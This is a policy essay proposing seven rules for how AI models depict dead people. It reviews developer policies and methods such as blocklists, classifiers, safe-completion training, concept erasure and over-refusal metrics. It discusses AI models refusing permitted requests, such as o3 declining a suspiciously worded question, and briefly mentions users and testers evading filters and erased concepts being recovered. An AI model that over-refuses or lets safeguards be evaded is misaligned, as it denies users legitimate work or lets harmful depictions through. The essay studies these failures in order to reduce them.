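A company whose model answers millions of requests has to write down how it wants the model to respond. The big developers have published rules for depicting real people in general, but most of these rules don't mention the dead.

### What developers' rules cover now

OpenAI's Model Spec (2025) describes how its models should behave. Users must follow OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) and, for pictures, *Creating images and videos in line with our policies* (2025). Anthropic has *Claude's Constitution* for the model and a *Usage Policy* for users. Google, Meta, xAI and Midjourney also have policies, but the table gives older versions, which the companies may have changed since.

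| Document | What it restricts | Dead people |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, usage policies, November 2026 | Using a likeness without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity" | Not mentioned |
| OpenAI, image and video rules, July 2025 | Editing pictures of "any real individual without their explicit consent" | Not mentioned |
| OpenAI, Model Spec, October 2025 | Hateful content about protected groups; extreme gore outside contexts such as history, news and art | These limits don't depend on whether the person is alive |
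| Anthropic, usage policy | Impersonation that misleads, but not "clearly disclosed parody, satire, or fiction" | Not mentioned |
| Google, *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, December 2024 | Undisclosed impersonation meant to deceive | Covered, in the words "living or dead" |
| Meta, acceptable use policy for its Llama 3 models, 2024 | Impersonation without consent, authorisation or a legal right | Apparently not mentioned |
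| xAI, acceptable use policy, 2025 | Pornographic depictions of real people; breaches of privacy or publicity rights | Apparently not mentioned |
| Midjourney, community guidelines, 2024 | Offensive or inflammatory images of public figures | Apparently not mentioned |

Rules that don't mention the dead can have odd results. A dead person can't give explicit consent, so OpenAI's 2025 rule on editing pictures, read literally, would stop a mother from making her late son smile in an old photograph. OpenAI's newer usage policies restrict a likeness only when people might think the result is authentic, so they would allow a clearly labelled depiction of Lincoln and forbid Diana's fabricated confession. But the word "consent" could suggest that OpenAI was thinking only of the living, in which case the confession would break the rules only because it is deceitful. OpenAI has updated the Model Spec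 since October 2025, most recently in August 2026, but none of the changes described in its *Model Release Notes* (2026) concerns likeness.

OpenAI has distinguished the living from the dead in at least one rule. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI has opened the floodgates for ChatGPT to make previously banned images* reports that the image generator OpenAI released in March 2025 could imitate a studio's style but still had restrictions on individual living artists.

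A product also may not follow its company's published policy. OpenAI acknowledges in the Model Spec that its released models do not yet fully follow that document, and Anthropic warns that its model, Claude, may not always meet the standards in the constitution. A model might therefore refuse the teacher's request to depict Lincoln even though the company's rules allow it.

### What the model has to find out

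The specification proposed here is more detailed than any of these policies, and no developer has adopted it. The model first has to establish six things:

- Is the person living, recently dead (within the past ten years) or long dead?
- Has anyone entitled to do so registered an objection, or given permission?
- Could a stranger mistake the result for a real recording?
- Is the conduct documented, harmlessly invented or seriously invented? An invention is serious if believing it would change what people think of the person or lead someone to act.
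- What purpose has the user stated?
- Where will people see or hear the result?

The model can judge realism and conduct from the request and the historical record, and it can look up objections in a register. Confirming a death needs more care. A model that finished training in July 2026 would treat Dolly Parton as alive unless it checked the news. That mistake would do little harm, since living people have stronger protection. The opposite mistake is dangerous, because a user can falsely report a death to get around the rules that protect the living. If the model can't confirm a death, it should make only depictions that would be harmless if the person were alive.

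The model usually has only the user's word for why a depiction is wanted and where it will be used. OpenAI handles such claims asymmetrically, which seems right. Its model should refuse a user who reveals an illicit purpose, even if it would give others the same information, but it shouldn't give a forbidden answer because of a convenient claim. In one of its examples, a man asks the model to change his mind about a candidate. The model gives him general arguments but won't tailor them to him, since otherwise anyone could pose as the person they wanted to manipulate. Similarly, calling a demeaning clip of Martin Luther King Jr. satire shouldn't make it acceptable, but a user who says "I want people to believe this" gives the model a reason to refuse.

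### Seven rules in order of priority

In these rules, a person is "protected" if they died recently, if a valid objection is on the register, or if they were never a public figure. Permission recorded by the estate or close family lifts the protection. The model checks the rules in order and applies the first one that fits.

1. Decline any depiction that realistically sexualises a real person, ridicules a group through them, taunts the bereaved, or shows realistic injury or death without a historical or news reason. No label, permission or stated purpose changes this.
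2. If the person is alive, apply the company's rules for living people.
3. If the depiction advertises or endorses something and the person is protected, decline and suggest an alternative.
4. If a stranger could tell at once that the scene is invented, comply, even if there is an objection.
5. If the scene re-creates something the person said or did in public, comply with a label, even if there is an objection.
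6. If the person was private and the user has a plausible tie to them, comply with any gentle request that would do no harm even if the user were lying. Add a label if strangers will see the result.
7. What remains is a realistic scene that never happened in public. If the person is protected or the invention is serious, change the style or the scene so that nobody could take it for real, and decline if the user insists on the realistic version. Otherwise comply with a label.

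Rule 3 comes before rule 4 so that a soap company can't use a cartoon of Parton without her estate's permission. Rules 4 and 5 apply even if someone objects, so President Marcos couldn't stop a cartoon of his father or a labelled re-creation of his father's speech announcing martial law.

Trump's picture of himself walking with Parton falls under rule 7, because she died recently and the walk never happened. Rule 7 also covers the artificial voice in *Roadrunner*, since Anthony Bourdain wrote his bleak email privately and never read it aloud. The film-makers could have used the voice if they had the family's recorded permission and labelled it. Otherwise, they could have had a narrator read the words.

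A company also has to decide who can relax each rule. OpenAI's rules have five levels of authority. Nobody can override the "root" rules. OpenAI can vary the "system" rules below them between products, but its customers can't. Rule 1 belongs at the root level and the others at the system level, where the company could relax rule 7 for a museum with a licence from an estate. A user couldn't get the rule relaxed just by typing that she had a licence.

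The register could record which uses an estate objects to. An estate could, for example, object to new songs but not to harmless fan videos. In March 2026, living users of the Sora app could similarly choose a stricter setting that limited embarrassing scenarios and major changes to their appearance, SecurityBrief UK reported.

### How long is "recently"?

OpenAI left "recently deceased" undefined. Under this proposal, "recently" means within ten years of the death. During that time, the model treats the person as if someone had already objected, so the family doesn't have to contact a company in the week of the funeral. After that, the model does so only if somebody registers an objection. The objection expires when the person's spouse, parents, siblings and children have all died, or seventy years after the person's own death, whichever comes first.

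A fixed number of years is easy for a model to apply and treats every family alike. Without one, the model or the company's staff would have to guess how much a family is still grieving, and two users might get different answers to the same request. German heirs keep their commercial right for ten years, and the first term in both Tennessee's law and the NO FAKES bill is also ten years. These periods only weakly support a ten-year rule, because judges and legislators chose them mostly with money in mind.

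Grief can last longer than the ten years, which is why objections can too. Robin Williams had been dead for eleven years when his daughter asked people to stop sending her videos of him.

Others will think ten years is too long. The European Court of Human Rights accepted a ban on the book about President Mitterrand's cancer in the days after his death, but not its continuation nine months later. A company that cared only about the first shock of bereavement might choose two years. But the book was true, whereas the ten-year wait applies only to realistic scenes that never happened and to unlicensed advertisements, neither of which seems urgent. Rules 4 and 5 let people mock the recently dead and re-create what they did in public without waiting. The people with most to lose are probably film-makers who want a digital replica to speak invented dialogue, and they can cast an actor instead.

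### What to do when the model isn't sure

OpenAI tells its models to default to inaction when two root-level principles conflict. That makes sense for rules about weapons, but for pictures of dead people it would mean refusing every confusing request, including many harmless ones.

A better default is to make a version that would be acceptable however the doubt is resolved. Suppose a student wants a photorealistic picture of two dead politicians at a meeting that may not have happened. If the model can't find out whether it did, it can offer an obviously imaginary version, such as a cartoon of the two men standing on a giant chessboard. It needs to decline only if that version would also break a rule.

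Changing the style works because most of the new danger comes from realism. In 2025 a writer at BGR pointed out that people who could draw political cartoons never needed ChatGPT to mock anyone, and that readers recognise a cartoon as satire. In the system card for *ChatGPT Images 2.5*, OpenAI warns that without safeguards, the model's greater realism could allow more convincing deepfakes of real people, places and events. Some artists want companies to treat realistic images differently from other styles. In *Feature Request*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, tong-118 proposed judging traditional fine art separately from photorealistic images of public figures, and a staff member logged the idea without promising anything.

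Changing the style has drawbacks. A history teacher may need the realism, and a drawing of Parton in a hospital bed could still upset her sister. A drawing can also mislead people about what happened, so it passes rule 4 only if people can tell that the event itself is invented.

The model should sometimes ask the user a question to choose between two versions it is willing to make. For example, it can ask who will hear a recording, because one for strangers needs a label and one for the family doesn't. It shouldn't use questions to decide whether to refuse. OpenAI says its model should "never ask the user to clarify their intent" for that purpose. A dishonest user will give whatever answer works, and an honest one may feel accused. The model should ask at most one question about which version to make and otherwise use the default.

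When the model declines, it should offer an alternative. OpenAI moved in this direction in September 2025, when it replaced the Model Spec's guidance on refusals with "safe completion", in which the model helps as far as it safely can.

### Conflicting national laws

Indiana protects a likeness for a hundred years after death, while Britain barely protects one. If a model followed the strictest law everywhere, China's rules about heroes and martyrs would limit what a cartoonist in Canada could draw with it. If it followed the law of the place where the dead person lived, it would have to research questions like where Marilyn Monroe legally resided, which her successors argued about for years.

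It seems better to apply the seven rules everywhere and add stricter local rules only where the law requires them. The company's lawyers would keep a table of those local rules, and the model would look up the user's country. For an advertisement, the model would ask the user where it will run. If an actor died twenty years ago and the register shows no objection, a coffee advertisement could depict the actor in Britain with a label, but in Cyprus it would need express consent. Permissive laws would not loosen the seven rules, so a British shop would still need permission to use a singer who died last month.

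If a model refuses a request because of a local law, it should tell the user. OpenAI has committed to being more open when it significantly changes a model's behaviour because of local laws, especially where fundamental human rights could be at stake. Openness won't help much if a government wants to suppress satire of its dead heroes. The company then has to choose between obeying and leaving the country, and it can't settle that choice by writing a specification.

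### The six requests

The table gives a verdict on each test request and then changes one fact, to show where the line falls.

| Request | Rule | Answer | Changed fact | New answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lincoln gives the Gettysburg Address | 5 | Comply with a label | He gives a new speech defending slavery | Change the scene to use what he really said about slavery |
| Thatcher as a vampire | 4 | Comply | She looks real and orders the police to shoot miners | Change the style so that the invention is obvious |
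| A racially demeaning clip of King | 1 | Decline and offer a scene from his life | The clip shows his 1963 arrest in Birmingham | Comply with a label |
| A singer who died last month endorses a shop | 3 | Decline and suggest an original voice | The estate has recorded its permission | Comply with a label |
| The widow's husband reads a story to their child | 6 | Comply | She doesn't say who will hear it | Ask who will hear it |
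| Diana makes a confession, realistic and unlabelled | 7 | Decline and offer an openly fictional scene | The words come from her 1995 BBC interview | Comply with a label |

The new answer on Diana is the least comfortable. She acknowledged an affair in that interview, so her confession is public and documented. But an inquiry found in 2021 that the journalist had obtained the interview by deceit, and Prince William said nobody should ever broadcast it again. Rule 5 overrides his wishes. Letting relatives withdraw important public statements from history seems worse, but a company could reasonably tell its model to offer a transcript first.

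Copyright can also change the answer. The Gettysburg Address is in the public domain, so the teacher can have the whole speech. King's estate owns the rights to "I Have a Dream", and OpenAI's Model Spec has a root rule about respecting creators' rights. A teacher who asked for that speech would probably get a depiction of King delivering a short extract at the Lincoln Memorial.

### Text personas

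A student who asks a chatbot to explain relativity "as Albert Einstein" knows that Einstein isn't typing. Text has no face or voice to mistake for a recording, so rule 4 would allow most text personas of famous people. Anthropic exempts clearly disclosed fiction from its ban on impersonation, and that exemption would cover the Einstein tutor. Its constitution, as quoted in the blogger Zvi's *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, also forbids Claude to deny being an AI to a user who sincerely wants to know, even while it plays a persona. Character.AI has a stricter rule, "Don't impersonate public figures or private individuals", as quoted in *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, a ConductAtlas page that compares companies' terms. Read literally, that rule would prohibit the Einstein tutor.

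The main danger is that people will copy sentences out of the conversation. Einstein already gets credit for many remarks he never made, and a line pasted into a school essay doesn't show that a model wrote it. The model should therefore use quotation marks only for real quotations and give their source. If the student asks which party Einstein would vote for today, the model should stop speaking as Einstein, explain that nobody knows, and describe what he wrote about politics.

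Personas of people who did terrible things need more care. The Nazi leaders' personas in the Historical Figures app played down their crimes, but a persona that argued for those crimes would be worse. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for a sample of extremist propaganda and an explanation of its harm. The model may quote an antisemitic leaflet if it identifies the source and explains what is wrong with it, but it may not repeat the leaflet's slogan without that framing. This suggests that a teacher who wants to "interview" Joseph Goebbels could get his documented words with commentary instead of an improvised character.

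A comic verse in the style of Parton is harmless, but a chatbot that talks as her every evening for a year is closer to a new performance and should need permission during the first ten years. If a developer gives any persona the dead person's voice, the persona becomes a digital replica and all seven rules apply in full.

### When a label is enough

Sora's labelling was unusually thorough. Digital Watch's *OpenAI details Sora 2 safeguards for likeness, audio, and harmful content* reports that every video carried visible and invisible signs of its origin, as well as C2PA metadata, a record of a file's origin in a format many companies share. Many videos also had a moving watermark with the creator's name, which is harder to crop out than a mark in one corner.

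Even a good label can disappear when someone copies or re-films a clip, so it helps to ask what viewers would believe without it. If the Lincoln video lost its label, some viewers might think that a film of him existed, but they would still hear what he really said, so a label is enough. A label isn't enough for Diana's false confession, because viewers who saw it unlabeled would believe something untrue and damaging about her. An announcement at the start of a clip, like the one Christopher Pelkey's avatar made, doesn't satisfy rule 4 because anyone can cut it off.

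A label also addresses only the complaint about deception. Zelda Williams objected to people "puppeteering" the dead, according to Axios, and labeling the result doesn't resolve that objection. Rules 1 and 3 therefore apply whether or not a depiction is labeled.

Where a label is useful, it should identify what the model invented. For a class, "Lincoln's words, with an invented voice" is more useful than "Made with AI" because students can see that they can rely on the words but not the voice.

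### Bright lines and judgement

Some companies prefer a simple prohibition. Under Adobe's *Content policy for artist names, known people, fictional characters* (2026), people who submit AI pictures to Adobe's stock library may not name real known people in their prompts, titles or keywords. This rule is easy to enforce and suits a marketplace whose customers often want pictures for advertising. In a general-purpose model, it would block a teacher as well as someone who wants a demeaning clip.

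Anthropic relies more on judgement. It wrote its constitution mainly for Claude to read, and uses words such as "virtue" and "wisdom" because it expects the model to reason with human concepts. A specification for such a model could use the word "cruel" without listing every cruel picture. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a mixture of background values and explicit rules.

The seven rules also combine bright lines with judgement. Rules 1 and 3 and the ten-year period are meant to be bright lines, though even rule 1 requires the model to recognise ridicule. They cover requests where users have a strong motive to argue and the harm is hard to undo. The model must use judgement to decide whether a scene is obviously invented or an invention is serious, because the answer depends on the person depicted. A realistic clip of a long-dead statesman eating pork would be trivial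 in most cases, but a serious falsehood if he was a devout Muslim.

Relying on judgement makes a model harder to predict, and a persistent user can keep rewording a request until the model accepts it. A company can limit both problems by adding close cases to the specification as examples and explaining how it decided each one. It would still have to revise some of them. For instance, it might treat a clip of Einstein praising a football team as trivial, then have to reconsider when a betting company posts it.

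## How can a model be trained to follow the rule?

A company can apply the seven rules without changing its model, by checking what users type and what the model produces. It can also retrain the model to apply the rules itself, or alter an image model so that it can no longer draw a particular person. Methods that change the model aren't always better, because they are harder to correct and can unintentionally damage its other abilities.

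### Blocking names

The shallowest method is a blocklist, which stops any conversation that contains a listed name. In late 2024 users discovered that ChatGPT had one. 404 Media's *Not Just David Mayer* reported that typing "David Mayer", "Jonathan Zittrain" or "Jonathan Turley" produced an error message and ended the chat. Asking ChatGPT to read Mayer's name backwards had the same result. An article in the AI Incident Database attributes the errors to a hard-coded filter on the model's output, and says the first name on the list was probably Brian Hood, an Australian mayor about whom ChatGPT had made false claims.

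Nobody outside OpenAI could tell which David Mayer the filter was for. A forum post, *Why does ChatGPT throw an error when outputting David Mayer*, suggested either the environmentalist David Mayer de Rothschild or a historian called David Mayer, and the filter treated them alike. It also stopped people who only wanted to discuss an article by Turley, a law professor. OpenAI soon unblocked Mayer's name but left several others blocked, according to The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things*.

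A blocklist of dead people would probably cause more trouble, because history lessons are full of harmless mentions of them. It would also miss any request that describes a person without naming them. But a list is quick and easy to change, and OpenAI adjusted its blocklists and other filters after testers tried to get around Sora 2's safeguards.

### Checking the request and the result

A classifier can improve on a blocklist by working out separately whom a request is about and what it would show them doing.

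A description can often identify a person without naming them. *Counterfactual Feature Steering for Adjacency-Preserving Identity Unlearning* (Shivam, Adjeroh and colleagues, 2026) measured how strongly different prompts activated the internal signal for Elon Musk in Stable Diffusion 1.4, a 2022 model. "CEO of Tesla" produced 63% as much signal as Musk's name, and "Founded SpaceX" produced 55%, while Bill Gates's name produced little. A classifier that used signals like these could recognise Martin Luther King Jr. from a description of a preacher at the Lincoln Memorial.

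To judge the conduct, a model has to interpret the request. For ChatGPT Images 2.5, OpenAI uses a "safety reasoning model" trained to reason about a prompt's intent and the company's content policies. The model examines the text, any uploaded picture and the finished image. OpenAI also analyses uploaded pictures and prompts in combination, because a portrait of King and an instruction to add a costume might each be harmless alone but harmful together.

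The system can also compare faces after generating an image. Face-recognition software turns each face into a list of numbers and scores how similar two lists are, with 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for strangers. The company then has to choose what score counts as a match. When Shivam and colleagues compared Stable Diffusion's own pictures of the same celebrity, made from three differently worded prompts, the scores ranged from about 0.15 to 0.66 depending on the celebrity. A threshold low enough to catch the worst likenesses would also catch many strangers. Newer models draw people more consistently, which should make matching easier. But even a perfect match only identifies the person, so it can't distinguish a respectful clip of King from a demeaning one.

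The system therefore also has to judge the scene, and some degrading scenes look innocent. Willison discusses the journalist Katie Notopoulos, who let anyone use her likeness in Sora and found that a stranger had made a video of her pregnant. The stranger's account contained nothing but such videos, which she recognised as fetish content. Willison calls this "an intractable problem" because it is hard to imagine a classifier that covers every fetish. No single frame broke an obvious rule, but the account's other videos showed the fetish. A system that checks one clip at a time would miss this, and a dead person could not notice the video herself.

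Determined users can evade all of these filters. OpenAI acknowledged when it released Sora 2 that some violations might still get through.

### Training on pairs that differ in one feature

Developers can also teach the model to apply the rules by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. Each example pairs a request with the right response, and training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make that response more likely.

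If every request about King in the training set is demeaning and ends in a refusal, the easiest pattern for the model to learn is to refuse anything about King. Developers can prevent this by training on pairs of requests that are identical except for the feature that should change the answer.

Suppose one request is for a realistic video of King delivering a short extract from his speech at the Lincoln Memorial in 1963. A second request has the same setting and style, but King acts out a racist stereotype at the lectern. The model should make the first video and label it. It should decline the second request and offer to make the first video instead. The requests differ only in what King does, so that must be the reason for the different answers.

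One pair is not enough, since the model might fasten on some other clue, such as the word "racist". The developers would add further variations:

| Request | Right response | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| King delivers an extract from his speech | Comply with a label | Refusing because of his name |
| King acts out a racist stereotype | Decline and offer the speech | Complying because he is a historical figure |
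| Another civil rights leader acts out the same stereotype | Decline and offer a scene from that person's life | Protecting only King |
| The user calls the demeaning scene satire | Decline and offer the speech | Accepting any stated purpose |
| King marches past a crowd with racist signs, as he did in Chicago in 1966 | Comply with a label | Refusing whenever racism appears |
| King gives a political speech he never gave | Change it to use his real words | Treating every dignified scene as accurate |

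Developers can use reinforcement learning, in which the model tries several responses and a grader rewards the better ones, instead of writing out every right response. The grader can be a reward model, which learns from people's ratings to predict how they would score a new response. It would also learn those people's tastes, much as the Supreme Court feared in *Hustler* that jurors would apply theirs. Alternatively, a language model can grade each response against written rules. Developers can then fix a bad rule by rewriting it, without collecting new ratings. For the King videos, the grader could check separately whether King actually said the words, whether the scene ridicules a group and whether there is a label.

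*FlowErase-RL* (2026) trains an image model to leave out an unwanted concept, using pairs of prompts that are identical except that one contains the concept. The model draws several pictures from the prompt with the concept and earns more reward the better they match the prompt without it. Other rounds of training reward it for drawing unrelated things well, and the balance between the two kinds of training depends on how successful the removal has been. In tests with objects, the trained model produced the unwanted ones 0.77% of the time and the ones it was supposed to keep 98.1% of the time. The rival method that was best at removing objects still produced the unwanted ones 3.82% of the time, and it produced the ones it was supposed to keep only 19.43% of the time.

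The tests covered nudity, artistic styles and objects, but not people. Developers could in principle use the King pair in the same way, rewarding the model for drawing the real speech when the prompt describes the demeaning scene. It is unclear how well this would work, because the difference between the two scenes is much subtler than the presence or absence of an object.

### Training a model to reason about a policy

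Language models can also learn to consult the rules before they answer. OpenAI calls its method deliberative alignment and used it for its reasoning models o1 and o3. As Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, explain, the first stage works like this:

1. Developers attach the relevant policy to a request and instruct a model to consult it before answering.
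2. They record the model's reasoning as well as its answer.
3. A second model, which also has the policy, discards examples with unsafe answers.
4. The developers train the new model on the request without the policy, with the recorded reasoning and answer as the target.

The new model learns to recall and apply the policy without being shown it. A stage of reinforcement learning follows. Melody Guan and colleagues, who introduced the method in 2024, reported that it made models harder to trick into unsafe answers and less likely to refuse harmless requests.

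It still left the model deciding whether to comply or refuse, and that decision could depend on wording. Yuan and colleagues asked o3 a technical question about igniting fireworks, worded in two ways. It answered the neutral version in full and refused the one that sounded more suspicious. A model with the same weakness might make the demeaning King video for someone who described it in neutral terms, and refuse a teacher who used an alarming word.

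Yuan and colleagues therefore changed what the training rewards. Their method, safe completion, judges the answer instead of the user's apparent intent. For each response $i$, the reward is

$$r_i = h_i \cdot s_i$$

Here $s_i$ measures safety, from 0 for a serious violation of the policy to 1 for full compliance, and $h_i$ measures helpfulness on the same scale. A response can score well on helpfulness either by doing what the user asked or by offering a good alternative. Because the reward multiplies the two scores, a helpful answer that seriously violates the policy gets a reward of 0.

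Some invented scores illustrate how this would apply to King. If the model makes the demeaning video, it might score 1 for helpfulness but 0 for safety, so its reward is 0. A bare refusal might score 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, so its reward is 0.1. A refusal that offers the documented speech might score 0.5 and 1, for a reward of 0.5. If the user asks for the documented speech to begin with, the reward is 1 for making it and 0.1 for refusing. Training on this reward therefore discourages needless refusals as well as violations.

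Yuan and colleagues tested the method by training two models that differed only in their safety training and giving them about 9,000 safety-related requests from real ChatGPT users. The safe-completion model was safer when the user's intent was unclear and about as safe otherwise, although it did slightly worse on malicious requests about illegal activity. When users had malicious aims, its safe answers scored more than one point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale, mainly because it explained itself and suggested alternatives. Human reviewers found the safe-completion model's answers more helpful 53% of the time and the other model's 30%.

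OpenAI then used the method to train GPT-5. GPT-5 gave safe answers more often than o3, by 9 percentage points when the user's intent was unclear and by 10 when it was malicious. GPT-5 also differed from o3 in many other ways, so the comparison between the two otherwise identical models is better evidence of the method's effect.

Work on both methods continued in 2026. *ALTSTEER* (2026) strictly separates requests a model should refuse from those it should fulfil, but adjusts the model's internal activity so that refusals include explanations and constructive alternatives. That would suit the first of the seven rules, which allows no partial compliance. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) attributes unsafe behaviour in reasoning models to the base models they were built from, and uses this link to make answers safer during generation.

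All of these results concern text models. Yuan and colleagues' requests covered illegal activity, erotica, hate and private information, but not pictures of anyone. A text model can often give a general answer that leaves out the dangerous details, but a demeaning video of King has no harmless general version. The nearest equivalent would be for the language model that receives the request to suggest a different scene.

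Something like this may already happen. OpenAI tested ChatGPT Images 2.5 with prompts designed to produce forbidden images. 77.0% of them led to a safe image, and the filters blocked another 21.9%. OpenAI doesn't explain why so many images were safe, and some of the prompts may have been ineffective.

### Erasing a person from an image model

Concept erasure changes an image model's weights so that it stops producing a given person even when the prompt names them. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, introduced an influential version. At each step, a diffusion model predicts the noise in the unfinished picture so that it can remove some. Their method trains the model to make a different prediction when it receives the unwanted name:

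$$n_{\text{new}}(x, c) \;\to\; n_{\text{old}}(x) - \eta\,\big[n_{\text{old}}(x, c) - n_{\text{old}}(x)\big]$$

- $x$ is the unfinished picture, and $c$ is the text to erase, such as "Martin Luther King".
- $n_{\text{new}}$ is the noise that the model predicts with its new weights, and $n_{\text{old}}$ is the noise that an unchanged copy of the original model predicts.
- $n_{\text{old}}(x)$ is the original model's prediction without any prompt, and $n_{\text{old}}(x, c)$ is its prediction with King's name.
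- The difference in brackets is what his name adds, which is the push towards his face.
- $\eta$ sets how strongly to push the other way.

Training adjusts the new weights until the model's prediction for King's name, on the left, matches the target on the right. The new model then steers the image away from his face instead of towards it, as the original would have. Gandikota and colleagues needed only 1,000 small adjustments, and they needed no photographs because the model generates its own training pictures.

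Nothing in this objective protects anybody else. Many later methods add a second term, as in the version that Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference*, start from:

$$\min_{\Delta}\ \|(W+\Delta)C_1 - WC_*\|^2 + \|\Delta C_0\|^2$$

$W$ is a set of weights through which the prompt influences the picture, and $\Delta$ is the change to them. $C_1$ represents the names to erase, $C_*$ a replacement such as "person", and $C_0$ the names to keep. The first term is small when the model treats King's name like the word "person". The second is small when the change has no effect on the names in $C_0$. The same change has to keep both terms small, so stronger erasure can do more damage. The second term directly protects only the names in $C_0$.

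Erasing many people one after another can severely damage a model's other outputs. Wu and colleagues erased 100 celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.4 one at a time, as a company would if estates applied one after another. They then asked another AI model to name the people in Stable Diffusion's pictures of 100 celebrities they had meant to keep. It named 70.6% correctly before the edits, but only 12.9% after edits with the 2023 method and none after edits with four other methods. Some methods also turned ordinary scenes into noise. Wu and colleagues' own method prevents much of the interference between successive edits. With it, 65.9% of the kept celebrities were still named correctly, while recognition of the erased ones fell from 88.0% to 3.5%.

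Erasing one person from a model can change how it depicts others. Upman, Jain and Gowda (2026), in *Erasing Without Collateral Damage*, report how much pictures of other celebrities changed when different methods removed Marilyn Monroe. They use FID, a statistical distance between two sets of pictures that is zero if the sets match. With MACE, a method that changes the model's weights, the distance was 76.2 for Bruce Lee and 73.1 for Tom Cruise. With their own method, which leaves the weights alone and intervenes while the model is drawing, it was 5.9 for Lee and 4.5 for Cruise. Leaving the weights alone doesn't guarantee a better result, since negative prompting, which only tells the model what to avoid, gave a distance of 113.1 for Lee.

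Shivam and colleagues also intervene during generation. On the face-recognition scale, pictures of the people they removed scored an average of 0.160 against the original model's pictures of them, while pictures of similar people, such as Abraham Lincoln for Barack Obama, scored 0.760. The effect on unrelated images was small. Across 10,000 ordinary captions, the distance from real photographs rose from 15.71 to 16.11. The footballers Cristiano Ronaldo and Lionel Messi were harder to separate because the model represents them in overlapping ways.

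Erasure methods also work poorly on group scenes. *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) tested prompts that named two celebrities, one to be removed and one to be kept. Most methods either altered the whole picture or failed to remove the target. Erasing King could therefore spoil a picture of President Lyndon Johnson signing the Civil Rights Act with King standing behind him.

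Erasure can also be incomplete. *A Concept is More Than a Word* (2026) found that erasing ten celebrities with varied prompts worked better than using their names alone, and did less damage to others. *PIU* (2026) argues that models that work from the measurements of a face instead of a name need a different kind of erasure. *FlowErase-RL* reports that methods designed for Stable Diffusion work poorly on FLUX, a newer model with a different structure, so results from Stable Diffusion may not apply to current products.

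Even perfect erasure would not make a model follow the seven rules. It would block the documented speech along with the demeaning scene, as removing King from the training data would.

The case for erasure is strongest for models that people can download and run at home, where no company can check the requests. Gandikota and colleagues had such models in mind and claimed that users could not undo the erasure. Other researchers have since recovered concepts that several such methods had supposedly removed, though erasure may still deter casual misuse.

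### Keeping the list outside the weights

The register of objections and permissions would change every week as estates registered, heirs granted or withdrew permission, and old objections expired. If each change required an edit to the weights, the damage could accumulate as it did in Wu and colleagues' experiment, and restoring one person might mean going back to an older version of the model. A database entry takes effect at once, and staff can inspect, correct or delete it without affecting anyone else.

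If a court ordered a company to block every depiction of someone, the company could still switch on a method like that of Shivam and colleagues for that person. The method needs about two hours of one-time preparation by the developer, plus a file of about 925 kilobytes for each person. The company can switch it off later because it doesn't change the model's weights. Shivam and colleagues say it won't stop users who control the software.

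The model itself should learn to judge what is degrading, because no list could describe every cruel scene. It also has to apply that judgement to people who will never be on a register, such as Jennifer Crecente, the murdered teenager whose father found a chatbot of her. What counts as degrading changes much more slowly than the register does. But a mistake takes longer to correct once it is in the weights. A company can reduce that risk by also giving the written rules to the separate model that checks the output, since staff can revise those instructions between rounds of training.

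When a request about King arrives, the system would look up his record and pass it to the model with the request. The record might state that he died in 1968 and that his estate objects to new realistic scenes. That objection wouldn't affect the documented speech, which the rules allow anyway, or the demeaning scene, which they always forbid. It would affect a realistic video of King buying coffee in a modern café, which the model would have to turn into something like a cartoon. If the estate withdrew its objection, the model could make the realistic version with a label that same day, without being retrained.

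## How can wrongful refusals and wrongful depictions be measured?

After training a model to follow its rules, a company still has to measure how often the model misapplies them. The over-refusal rate is the share of allowed requests that the model declines, and the under-refusal rate is the share of forbidden requests that it fulfils. The company needs both rates because refusing every request would bring the under-refusal rate to zero, and refusing none would do the same for the over-refusal rate.

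Developers don't always publish measurements of both wrongful refusals and wrongful depictions. OpenAI published both for Sora 2's filters in 2025. But its September 2026 system card for ChatGPT Images 2.5 covers only prompts designed to produce forbidden images, and OpenAI reports that 1.09% of them got a forbidden image past the filters. Because the test included no legitimate requests, a system that also refused all requests from history teachers could have had the same result.

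### Why most refusals can be mistakes

Suppose users make 1,000,000 requests that name a dead person, 2% of these requests are forbidden, and a filter correctly classifies 95% of the forbidden requests and 95% of the permitted ones.

| | Forbidden requests | Allowed requests | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped | 19,000 | 49,000 | 68,000 |
| Let through | 1,000 | 931,000 | 932,000 |

Of the 68,000 refusals, 49,000 are wrong, which is 72%. The filter errs equally often on both kinds of request, but there are forty-nine times as many allowed ones. In general, if $f$ is the forbidden share of requests, $o$ the over-refusal rate and $u$ the under-refusal rate, then

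$$\text{share of refusals that are wrong} = \frac{o(1-f)}{o(1-f)+(1-u)f}$$

If accuracy on allowed requests rises to 99% and nothing else changes, the filter wrongly stops 9,800 requests, and the share falls to 34%. To lower the share to 10%, the filter would have to judge 99.8% of allowed requests correctly.

The 2% is invented, because no company seems to have published the real figure, and the result depends heavily on it. If 10% of requests were forbidden, 32% of the original filter's refusals would be wrong. On a test set that was half forbidden, only 5% would be, so a filter that looks excellent in testing may turn away mostly teachers once people use it. Overall accuracy is even less informative, because the filter in the example judges 95% of all requests correctly, while one that never refused anything would judge 98% correctly.

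The 1,000 forbidden clips the filter misses might do more harm than the 49,000 wrongful refusals, because thousands of people can watch one demeaning video of Martin Luther King Jr., while a teacher who can't get a video of Lincoln loses part of a lesson. So these counts don't show that the filter is too strict. A company has to decide how many wrongful refusals it would accept to prevent one such clip, and it needs both rates to do that.

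### What existing tests cover

Researchers first measured over-refusal in models that write text. According to *OVERT* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025), XSTest (2023) has 250 handwritten prompts that sound dangerous but aren't, and OR-Bench (2024) has about 80,000 generated by language models. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) tests models on 214 prompts from XSTest and 962 from OR-Bench, and counts both direct and indirect refusals.

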